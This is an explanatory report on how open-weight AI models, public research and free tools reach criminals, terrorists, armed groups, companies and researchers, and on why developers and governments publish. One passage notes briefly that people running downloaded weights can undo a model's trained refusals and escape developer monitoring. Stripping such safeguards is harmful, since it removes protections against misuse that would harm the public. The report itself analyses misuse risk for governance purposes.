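# How Open AI Research, Open Models and Free Tools Spread AI Capabilities to Nonstate Actors

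## What can be downloaded, and who counts as a nonstate actor

Much artificial intelligence (AI) research is public. Universities and companies publish papers on their methods, programmers share code, and some firms, including Alibaba, Meta and DeepSeek, let anyone download trained models and run them privately. The same files are available to a business that wants a customer-service chatbot, a fraudster, an insurgent group or a person planning an attack alone. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how much that matters.

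A nonstate actor is a person or organisation that is not part of a government. Security writers often use the term only for violent groups, but the wider meaning is more useful here because it includes the few large companies that have built the most advanced AI.

### How a model is built and run

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that set how strongly each part of the program's network influences the next. Training finds good values for the weights. The program makes a prediction about an example, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it, and this repeats over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, the first and most computationally intensive stage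 of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers compare training efforts by their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used. They call the most capable general-purpose models of the day frontier models.

A trained model's weights are stored as a file. Running the model to get answers or actions from it is called inference, and it takes far less hardware than training. A model with one billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop. One with 100 billion fills 200 gigabytes and needs at least three of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) puts the price of that chip at roughly $40,000.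 Hobbyists reduce the memory a model needs by storing each weight less precisely. At half a byte per weight, the larger model shrinks to 50 gigabytes and fits on one chip, with some loss of quality. Anyone who cannot buy the hardware can rent it from a cloud company.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small, chosen set of data, such as radiology images or text in a minority language. It changes the model's weights, so a person needs either a copy of them or a developer that sells fine-tuning as a service. Distillation requires only a model's outputs, so it also works on models whose weights are secret. An engineer collects the outputs of a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model on them, and the student gains some of the teacher's ability. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples, according to the *International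 AI Safety Report 2026*. Distillation alone cannot push capabilities past the frontier, because someone has to build the teacher first.

### What developers release

Releases differ mostly in how much work they leave to the recipient.

| Release | What a recipient can do with it unaided | What the recipient must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | Learn a method and the evidence for it | Programmers, data, computing power |
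| Code | Run or alter the software that trains or operates a model | Data and computing power, or somebody else's weights |
| Dataset | Study it, or check a model's performance against it | Code and computing power, to train anything on it |
| Weights | Run the model in private, fine-tune it, copy it, pass it on | A machine with enough memory and some software skill |
| Finished application | Use a model through a ready-made interface | A computer, sometimes only a browser |
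| Hosted service | Send requests to a model on the developer's machines | An account, often a payment, and the developer's continued consent |

Weights differ from other downloads because they are the result of training, the expensive step. Someone with a copy of a frontier model's weights doesn't need the hundreds of millions of dollars it would take to train the model from a paper describing it.

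An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Companies and newspapers often call such models "open source", but an open-source model also comes with its code and enough information about its training data and method for others to study and rebuild it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, argues in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* that users cannot fully audit or repair a model with the weights alone. Meta's Llama models are a standard example of open-weight models that are not open source, because their licence restricts use and Meta has not released the training code. Documentation is poor across the field. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 shared models in which only 14% disclosed their training data and 32% specified a licence.

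The distinction matters less for misuse than for science. A researcher needs the data to find out what a model learned from, but running the model or adapting it to a new purpose requires only the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) therefore treats access to weights as the point that matters for governance.

A closed model is one that people can use only through its developer's own service, which lets the developer apply several safeguards against misuse. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious accounts and shut them down. When someone runs downloaded weights on a private machine, the developer cannot filter or monitor that use, and the user can often undo the trained refusals as well. The developer also cannot take back the weights after releasing them. A website may delete its copy, and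 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers such removal a real barrier to casual misusers, but a motivated person can look for copies that others have kept.

### How much is on offer

Most of this material passes through the website of Hugging Face, an American company. *The ATOM Report* (2026) describes the site as the primary destination for open models. It hosts weights, datasets and "Spaces", which Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* presents as a simple way to host demonstration applications. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, counted 368,944 text-generation models on the site on 26 May 2026, along with 100,333 text-to-image, 5,670 text-to-speech and 1,723 text-to-video models. Özcan and colleagues reported a little over 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025. *Learning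 From the Best* (2026) found 2,669,509 public repositories for models of all kinds on 28 February 2026. Shared datasets reached one million in May 2026, according to AI World's *Hugging Face reaches 1 million datasets on their platform* (2026).

CSIS adds that a would-be propagandist could download any of the 368,944 as the starting point for an extremist chatbot. That is roughly true but not very informative. Hugging Face (2026) reported that about half of all the models on its site have fewer than 200 downloads each, while the 200 most popular account for 49.6% of all downloads. Many models are also variants of others. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that its some 460 Qwen models had given rise to more than 300,000 derivatives. Most downloads are of small models. Among models whose size is on record, theCUBE Research, a technology analysis firm, attributes 83% of all-time downloads to those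 with fewer than one billion weights and about 1% to those with more than 100 billion. The smaller models do jobs like search and document tagging.

The size of the catalogue is a poor guide to danger. A tiny fraction of its models are distinct and highly capable, but a capable attacker needs only one. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent tests, a delay known as the capability lag.

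### The kinds of nonstate actor

Developers' own safety policies tend to describe potential attackers vaguely. In a thesis at Tsinghua University, Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve companies' policies and found phrases such as "low-skilled actor" or simply "terrorists". Several policies had no description. Zhang proposes rating an actor on six things separately: skill with AI, prior knowledge of the field in question, organisation, equipment, money and time. Actors often rate high on some of these and low on others. For example, an actor with little money may be an expert in the field.

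**Lone individuals** usually have a consumer computer, perhaps a $20-a-month chatbot subscription, and very little money. Zhang estimates that the 2010 stabbing of British MP Stephen Timms cost at most $75. Most lone individuals have no relevant skills, but one of Zhang's worked examples is a radicalised microbiology graduate with less than $1,000 and access to a university laboratory.

**Criminal groups** have more money and a clearer motive. Zhang's example is a group of five people who have between $50,000 and $1 million, rent computing equipment and want to be paid within the week. They are comfortable with software but know little about any particular victim. Organisations like Conti, a gang that locked victims' files and demanded ransom, are at the top of the trade. Zhang places their campaigns in the range of $1 million to $10 million.

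Most **terrorist organisations** have less money than their reputation suggests. Oftedal's 2015 analysis of forty plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, on which Zhang relies, found that nearly all cost under $50,000 in 2026 dollars. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost around $900,000, also in 2026 dollars. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, was a clear exception, spending about $69 million on its sarin programme. Few members of such groups are scientists or engineers, and failed experiments waste money or attract the police. CSIS therefore describes these groups as conservative; guns and several types of bomb made up over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. It expects them to adopt AI tools already in wide use, as the Islamic State did with social media, rather than develop their own.

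**Armed groups that hold territory** gain taxes, workshops, recruits and time from it, and some have a friendly government's support. Hezbollah in Lebanon has drones and precision-guided munitions. In Zhang's scheme, an organisation of a hundred or more people can run several projects at once and keep what it has learned when individuals leave. Such a group could afford the handful of data-centre chips that a large open-weight model needs, if it could smuggle them in and keep them powered.

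**Companies** range from two-person start-ups to the AI developers themselves. Over 30% of the Fortune 500, the largest American firms by revenue, keep verified accounts on Hugging Face. Established companies can hire engineers and rent thousands of chips, but hardly any could pay for a frontier training run. Private military companies count as both companies and armed groups.

**Journalists, researchers and activists** typically have small budgets and, at universities, some access to shared computing clusters. Many are highly skilled. Downloadable weights suit them because they can examine the model directly, and reporters can analyse leaked documents without sending them to anyone's server. Unaffiliated programmers also adapt and compress other people's models. Models from independent developers rose from 17% of downloads on Hugging Face before 2022 to 39% in 2025. Few of these programmers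 intend harm, but their work is a large part of why a model built for a data centre can end up running on a laptop, including one owned by someone who does.

### Obtaining, using and gaining

Arguments about open release often conflate three questions: whether an actor can obtain a capability, whether the actor can use it, and whether using it leaves the actor better off than the alternatives would.

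Obtaining an open-weight model is the easy part, since it takes only an internet connection and enough storage. The catalogue figures above concern only this step.

It is harder to establish whether a nonstate actor can use a model than whether it can obtain one. Running a model takes a suitable machine and some competence, though far less than it used to, since AI systems can help with the set-up. Acting on the model's answers can take much more. Written instructions do not convey tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice, and Zhang cites research that identifies it as a binding constraint on weapons programmes. CSIS similarly notes that many attacks of all kinds fail because of stress, inexperience or bad logistics. Almost none of this applies to a task done entirely on a computer, such as writing a fraudulent email, so obtaining the model comes close to being able to use it.

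Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better someone does at a task with AI than with the other resources they have, such as a search engine, a textbook or a knowledgeable friend. Uplift depends as much on the person as on the model. The microbiology graduate in Zhang's example would learn little from a chatbot's account of basic biology but might benefit from help with planning, whereas the five criminals would want the background knowledge they lack. A news report that a criminal used a chatbot therefore doesn't establish how much uplift it provided, if any.

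If a closed chatbot would have answered the same question, a downloaded model gives the user no extra knowledge. It still provides privacy and the certainty that nobody can withdraw the model, which may matter a lot to someone with reason to hide.

Marginal risk applies the same reasoning to a release instead of a person. It is the risk that publishing a model adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow. Many researchers think this is the right test for deciding what to publish. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that each new model becomes one of the existing tools that the next is compared with, so a long series of releases, each only slightly riskier than the last, can add up to a large increase in risk that nobody had to justify as a whole.

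## Why researchers and companies publish their AI

Researchers publish because their profession rewards it. Companies publish when wide use of a model is worth more to them than the sales they give up. Several have reversed course within a year or two as that calculation changed, so companies' statements about openness don't reliably predict what they will release next.

### Academic habits

Machine learning, the branch of computer science behind modern AI, had a culture of free publication long before its results were worth much money. In 2001, forty editorial board members of the journal *Machine Learning* resigned over its restricted access and backed a free rival. When the publisher of *Nature* announced a subscription journal on machine intelligence in 2018, more than 3,000 researchers pledged not to write or review for it. Most researchers now post preprints, papers that reviewers have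 not yet approved, on the free server arXiv, and the main conferences publish accepted papers online for free.

Code sharing came later and is less complete. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau et al., 2021) examines NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, after its organisers began encouraging authors to submit code. The share of accepted papers with code rose from just under half in 2018 to nearly three quarters in 2019.

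These habits make replication faster. Other groups can learn from a preprint which idea worked, so they don't have to try the ones that didn't. Code shows the details that a paper leaves vague. A benchmark, a standard set of test questions, lets a group check that its copy performs as well as the original. After that, the main obstacle is the cost of computing. In June 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. A year later, OpenAI had built its first GPT model on it.

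Company laboratories hired researchers from universities and adopted some academic customs, including publishing details that few companies would reveal about a product they planned to sell. In 2022, for example, Meta offered researchers a model called OPT and published the logbook in which its engineers had recorded weeks of hardware failures and restarts.

### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

OpenAI made the first prominent attempt to hold a language model back. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion weights and could write passable news stories. It published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then the delay had little effect, because two recent graduates of Brown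 University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own version in August after training it with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing.

OpenAI never published the weights of the next model, GPT-3. When it began selling access in June 2020, it said it had chosen this over releasing the model because the revenue would pay for research, few outsiders could run so large a model, and it could cut off users who abused it. Selling access served both its commercial and its safety aims, so the decision is poor evidence of which mattered more.

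In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion weights, and offered it to researchers who applied and agreed not to use it commercially. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Programmers soon got the smallest version running on laptops, and a Stanford team spent under $600 turning it into a chatbot, Alpaca, by training it on the outputs of an OpenAI model. The team soon took its public demo offline, partly because it gave false and offensive answers, but other people already had the code and training examples.

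US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta in June to ask how it had weighed the risk of misuse. In July Meta released Llama 2 for almost anyone to download, with free commercial use for all but the largest companies. Meta did not present this as a response to the leak, but the leak had shown that vetting applicants could not keep the weights private once thousands of people were eligible for a copy.

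DeepSeek, a laboratory that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 worked through a problem step by step before answering, as OpenAI's o1 had done since September 2024. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from users and said little about how it had trained the model. DeepSeek displayed R1's reasoning, described the training method in a paper and published the weights under a licence that permits nearly any use. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, maintains that nobody did economically valuable work with R1. That is probably too strong, but R1 did matter most as a demonstration that a Chinese company with limited access to advanced chips could come close to an American company's unpublished advance in about four months.

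Days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Reddit that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" over open release, though he said not everyone at OpenAI agreed. In August 2025 OpenAI published the two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The smaller one could run on a good laptop. Altman presented them as a way for the world to build on American technology and democratic values. Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5, a stronger model, as a closed service.

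Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and published the weights ten days later. On Moonshot's own tests, it ranked just behind the best American models. According to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion weights and its files fill 1.56 terabytes. Very few individuals can run a model that large themselves, but on the day of release seven companies were already selling access to it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. A person who rents K3 gives up the privacy of a home machine but can switch to another host if one refuses service.

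Several large releases followed in the next few months. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August, and Meta published those of Muse Spark Open in October. Later that month, the French company Mistral released its trillion-parameter model Large 4, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Amazon released Ergo on 1 December.

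### What companies gain

Companies also publish to recruit researchers, who build their reputations on published work and couldn't do that at a company that forbids it. Apple, long secretive, announced in December 2016 that its AI researchers could publish. In a July 2024 interview, translated from Chinese on MR Online, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says that giving work away "attracts talent" and that the company's real protection against competitors is what its team knows. In another English version, quoted in UTS's *What does the man behind DeepSeek want?*, he says "we don't lose anything" by publishing code and papers.

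DeepSeek's conduct has matched this so far. It kept publishing weights after R1 made it famous, and in February 2025 it released some of the internal software it used to train and run its models for free. But high pay can also attract good researchers. In 2025, Meta recruited staff for a new research unit with pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Kahn (2026) in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*. The unit's first model was closed.

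Companies also publish in the hope of setting a standard. Google and Meta both gave away software for building neural networks, and Meta's PyTorch became the usual choice in research. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hoped that Llama would similarly become the industry standard. He complained about Apple's restrictions on Meta's phone apps and did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's AI as well.

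Weights have turned out to be a weaker standard than software, because the same programs can run nearly everyone's models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists seven programs that work with its new model, most of which also run Qwen or Kimi. Programmers can often switch from one company's model to another's quickly, so Llama's early lead did not stop developers from moving to Alibaba's models. Shared software also means that anyone who has learned to run one downloaded model can run the next.

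A more immediate aim is to win developers, some of whom later become paying customers. Moonshot lost users after DeepSeek released R1, and *Moonshot AI Joins Big Chinese Open Source Wave* describes open release as a way for such companies to show what they can do and build a following. Moonshot's licence terms have become stricter as its position has changed. The licence for Kimi K2, released in July 2025, required little more than that very large commercial users display the model's name. The K3 licence requires companies that sell access to models and have annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports a "modified MIT licence", but Willison quotes the new clause and notes that Moonshot no longer uses that name.

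Moonshot also needed other companies' computers. Three days after unveiling K3, it stopped accepting new subscriptions because it could not meet demand. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, argues in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights lets a company short of chips reach customers through hosts that have plenty. US export controls make the strategy more attractive to Chinese developers, though Chan does not think they fully explain it. The licence fits this account well, because Moonshot reaches more customers through other hosts and tries to collect payment from the biggest ones. Most of the first seven hosts charged the same price as Moonshot, so they were not yet undercutting it.

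For other developers, a free model helps sell another product or service. Alibaba and Amazon rent out computing power, and a customer who adopts an open model needs somewhere to run it. Z.ai, another Beijing company, told investors before its share sale in January 2026 that most of its revenue came from installing models on customers' own machines. This gives it good reason to publish, although later that year it delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights.

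Some releases may also be meant to hurt competitors, because a free model that does most of what a paid one does pushes down the paid model's price. Companies rarely admit to this motive, so the evidence is indirect. Meta was in a position to act on it. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue the way it would a closed provider's (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*). Meta's advertising revenue was $59.36 billion in a single quarter, according to PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*.

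Developers of closed models feel threatened. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, which sells closed models, responded to K3 by warning that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism". Cloutier and colleagues also think that cheap open models could be disastrous for the leading laboratories' profit margins if the open models stay capable enough. Fireworks, one company that hosts such models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March 2026. But the damage so far looks modest. According to the same analysis, Anthropic added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue between May 2025 and August 2026.

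Catching up with the leaders is the motive that best fits the record. A company with the second-best model cannot charge much for it and has fewer secrets to protect. Mistral made its name with open weights in 2023, but it kept a new model closed in February 2024, when it considered that model close to the best and had a new partnership with Microsoft. It returned to unrestricted weights for its flagship in December 2025, after it had fallen well behind. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that Amazon's open-weight Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Amazon pitches Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models, and it is too early to say whether the company will also publish a model that leads the field.

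Alibaba changed direction twice in 2026. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reports that it kept the weights of its strongest models private, published only smaller ones and began charging for a programming tool, Qwen Code. Then Moonshot released K3. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Alibaba unveiled its own 2.4-trillion-weight model on 2 August and published the weights within a week, the first time it had done so for a model in its top "Max" tier. The downloadable version handles only text, so Alibaba still withheld some of the model's capabilities.

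DeepSeek fits the pattern less well, because it kept publishing when it was the most admired open developer in the world. Part of Liang's explanation is that secrecy delays competitors only briefly. Cloutier and colleagues agree that rival laboratories identify each important advance, work out how it was done and copy it. If that is right, a developer that publishes loses a lead of only months, or almost nothing if it has no lead.

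### Meta's changes of course

Meta is the best test of stated motives because Zuckerberg has explained his reasons at length and the company has changed its policy more than once. In 2024 he argued that open release would spread AI's benefits and prevent a few companies from controlling it. He also said on a podcast that a significant change in capabilities might make a model unsafe to publish. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every field, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source".

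Meta released Llama 4 openly in April 2025, but the model was disappointing. A year later Meta launched Muse Spark, which was competitive with the leading models on many tests, and kept it closed. Kahn notes that Meta restricted access even more than its rivals did, since outsiders could use the model only in Meta's own products or through a private trial for selected partners. Meta said it hoped to release later versions openly.

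Meta kept that promise. On 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) describes it as small enough for a computer with one consumer graphics chip. Its Apache 2.0 licence allows almost any use. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published the same day, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would "resume releasing some open source models" now that its new laboratory was running. Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October.

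Safety concerns do not explain this sequence very well. Muse Spark Open is much more capable than any Llama model, yet Meta published it fifteen months after Zuckerberg's warning. Meta says that it gave the model extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds in the company's framework for severe risks. Meta did less for Llama 4. Özcan and colleagues point out that it published no assessment of that model against its own safety framework. Better precautions could therefore account for some of the change.

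Competition explains more of Meta's shifts between closed and open models. Meta closed its model when it had just regained ground. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that by August the company was trying to recover momentum after falling short of OpenAI and Anthropic. In his essay, Zuckerberg calls even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable", which is a reason to keep weights private. He also describes laboratories that keep powerful models for themselves as the most dangerous scenario, though Meta had kept Muse Spark's weights private for six months.

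Meta now sells developers access to Muse, and Zuckerberg plans to auction computing power to people who want more of it. This weakens his 2024 argument that Meta did not need to sell AI. The licence for Muse Spark Open accordingly has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers, but not all, use the model for free.

Such commercial terms matter to companies with lawyers but very little to fraudsters. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adapted Meta's models despite an explicit ban in the licence. Companies that want their models widely used also have good reason to make them easy to run. Meta used Apple's software to fit Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights, onto two desktop computers. These computers are expensive for a hobbyist, but a criminal group with $50,000 or more could easily afford them.

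### What governments want

The US government supports open models mainly to stay ahead of China. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House argued that open models let start-ups build products without depending on a closed provider, that businesses and agencies can use them without sending sensitive data to a vendor, and that scientists need them for research. It also wanted American models to become global standards. The plan promised to help start-ups and academics get computing power, but left each developer to decide whether to publish its models.

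Despite its enthusiasm, the administration has promised to stop Chinese companies from using distillation to copy features of American models, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). Zuckerberg objects that open development involves models learning from other models, and that the United States cannot lead in it under such restrictions. Meta would benefit from looser rules, but the conflict he describes is real, because a government cannot fully achieve both the wide spread of American models and control over what foreign competitors learn from them.

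China's leaders make a similar case with the roles reversed. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing". Free Chinese models win users abroad and make American export controls less effective. Liang told an interviewer that a company that shares its work "will have soft power", according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. Official encouragement still leaves companies some choice. Alibaba closed its best models in the first half of 2026 and opened them again only after a domestic rival opened its own.

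Smaller countries have less to gain from secrecy, since none of them has a leading model to protect. The French government provided the supercomputer on which an international group of researchers trained BLOOM, an open model released in 2022. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre went further with Apertus in 2025, publishing the training data and code as well as the weights. Such projects give a country a model that it can inspect and that no foreign company can withdraw. They also add to the models available to everyone else, though both were far less capable than the leading models.

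### What the leading developers no longer publish

While more companies were releasing weights, the leading ones were disclosing less about how they trained their best models. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, its main sources of data and the computing power used. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omitted all three, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time and that safety would become more important later.

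Google also became less open. By 2025 it was delaying some strategically valuable papers from its DeepMind laboratory for six months, according to current and former staff who spoke to the Financial Times. Publishing still helped its researchers' careers, but Google's publication of the transformer had helped OpenAI build a rival business.

Lawsuits give companies another reason not to disclose their training data. Meta's paper on the first LLaMA listed its training data, including a collection of pirated books, and writers cited the paper when they sued Meta. Five months after that paper, Meta released Llama 2's weights more openly but described its training data only as a new mixture from publicly available sources.

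The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, in which academics score developers out of 100 on what they disclose, recorded an average of about 41 in 2025, down from 58 in 2024. The questions changed between editions, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Leading developers still publish a great deal about safety tests and what their models can do. They disclose far less about data and training methods, which competitors would most like to know about.

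Much of the public knowledge about training very large models now comes from developers trying to catch up. Lv reports that Moonshot published K3's weights with a detailed technical report and three of the software tools it had used in training. Another laboratory with thousands of chips can learn a lot from the report and tools, but they are of little use to a criminal or an insurgent, who needs only the finished weights.

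## What theory and the history of technology predict

Arguments about open AI often rest on general claims about how technology spreads. The security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin argues that cheap, adaptable inventions strengthen violent groups against states. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that money and the ability to reorganise determine who benefits. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe ask when published research helps attackers more than defenders, while Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown ask how falling costs affect the gap between rich and poor developers. The four arguments are mostly compatible. If they are right, the richest developers will move further ahead, but many nonstate actors will still gain a given AI capability some years after it first appears, and what they do with it will depend heavily on their skills and organisation.

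### Dynamite and the Kalashnikov

Cronin (2020), in *Power to the people*, argues that open technological revolutions shift power towards individuals and small groups, which she calls "lethal empowerment". In an open revolution, members of the public can buy the new technology, alter it and find their own uses for it, whereas in a closed one, such as the nuclear revolution, governments and elites restrict access. States also gain from open revolutions, but more slowly.

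Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 for mining and construction. Revolutionaries soon made bombs small enough to carry, and a group of them killed Tsar Alexander II in 1881. Hammes (2020), in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, reports that the vast majority of the 1,291 bombings in Cronin's data happened within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. Attacks became more common as dynamite became cheaper. The Soviet government first kept the Kalashnikov rifle secret, then gave it to allies and client forces to win influence. The rifle gave insurgents at least equal firepower in close fights, and Cronin links its spread to a rise in their success rate after 1945.

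The factory finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because explosives factories served mines, railways and growing cities, and industrial regions also had many anarchists and targets. The effect of regulation is stronger evidence. Hammes writes that controls on dynamite reduced bombings in Europe, whereas the United States failed to regulate it and the bombings continued until the country dealt with the grievances behind them. So both supply and motive mattered. Cronin also chose two technologies that did arm violent groups, so we can't learn from them how often a cheap, adaptable technology made no difference.

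Cronin finds that such groups are drawn to technology that is accessible, cheap, simple, easy to move and hide, effective, and useful for many purposes, including ones its makers did not expect. Open-weight models have most of these traits. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, fits on a USB stick. Their effectiveness is in doubt because, while dynamite does its damage directly, a model produces only text, images, code or commands, and the harm depends on what a person or machine does with them.

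Cronin also found that insurgents have rarely used the newest technology and have instead adapted what was already common. If that holds for AI, a small model that is a year or two old may matter more to a violent group than Kimi K3 does.

Governments could license dynamite factories, but that remedy is harder to apply to open models because anyone who has the file can copy it. A model can also be reused, whereas each stick of dynamite worked only once. The Kalashnikov is perhaps a closer parallel, since Washington and Beijing both promote their countries' open models partly to gain influence abroad, as Moscow did with the rifle.

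### Money and organisation

Horowitz set out his adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) to explain why armed forces that know about an innovation often fail to adopt it. One obstacle is cost, which is high when each unit is expensive and no civilian market brings the price down. The other is organisational change, which Horowitz expects to be easier for organisations that are young, spend resources on experiments and define their job broadly.

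Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and reorganisation, and few navies have mastered them. Suicide bombing costs very little but changes how a group recruits, trains and plans. Horowitz found that many younger groups adopted it but older groups with settled methods, such as the Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland and ETA in Spain, did not, which a theory based on money alone would have failed to predict.

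For AI, the theory applies differently to building a model and using one. Training a frontier model requires large sums and an unusual organisation. Downloading one requires little money, so organisation becomes the main constraint, and how much it limits a group depends on the task. A fraud gang that replaces a hired writer with a chatbot barely has to change. A militia that wants a model to guide its drones needs technicians, spare parts, somewhere to test and commanders who will rely on the result. It also has to recognise that a model could do this, which is the subject of affordance theory.

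Hammes gives an example of easy adoption from Mogadishu in 1993, when Somali clansmen used handheld radios and mobile phones to gather whole neighbourhoods against an American raid. The clans presumably already had most of the organisation they needed, and the radios and phones let them gather people faster.

The theory fits software less well in one respect, because people who use software can inherit much of the work that others have done, while a navy has to build its own experience. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, divide potential users of open weights into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to a developer's. They warn that a professional team can alter a model and republish it for ordinary users, who need only run it. Some of the framework's contributors work for Z.ai,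 which publishes open models, so the warning goes against their employer's interest. One capable group can therefore supply the technical skill for thousands of others, but not discipline, secrecy or practice in a laboratory, so adoption capacity should remain a stronger barrier to physical attacks than to fraud.

### When publication helps attackers

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) consider only how publishing research affects deliberate misuse, not how it benefits science and the economy. They argue that a publication's value to an attacker depends on whether the attacker would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether the attacker can apply it. The attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone," competent enough to use the research but not to produce it themselves.

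What a researcher releases determines who falls in that zone. A new insight mainly helps strong engineers who had missed it, code helps weaker engineers, and model weights help people who could not pay for the training.

Defenders also need a fix that works and that they can afford to distribute. In software, a company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system. Nuclear engineering is a worse case still, because a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone build better protection against a nuclear weapon.

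Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often harder to fix than a software flaw because it exploits ordinary social habits. They cite criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The fraud exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which no company can patch. Software that detects AI output may help, but attackers can use the same software to discard whatever it catches. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

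They offer a way of thinking but no measurements. Their leading example, GPT-2, gave them little support at the time because OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse. But GPT-2 wrote poorly by later standards, so its record is weak evidence about stronger models.

Since then, even software has become less favourable to openness. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a race between a defender and an attacker over newly found software flaws. The defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker has fewer steps and can also learn from the patch once it is out. In each round, both sides attempt a step, and each side's chance of success depends on the AI model it holds.

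Giving both sides a better model at the same time did not help the defender and could leave it worse off, because the attacker still had the shorter path. Giving the defender the model first reduced attacks. The success rates came from a panel of language models, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. In at least one encouraging case, Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release.

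Publishing weights without warning gives attackers and defenders the model at the same time, but a developer can let defenders use it first. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, giving access to vetted security partners, then to a wider group, and publishing the weights after completing its safety evaluations. This helps most when attackers have nothing comparable, so a developer that trails the frontier can give defenders less of a head start.

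### Falling costs and a moving frontier

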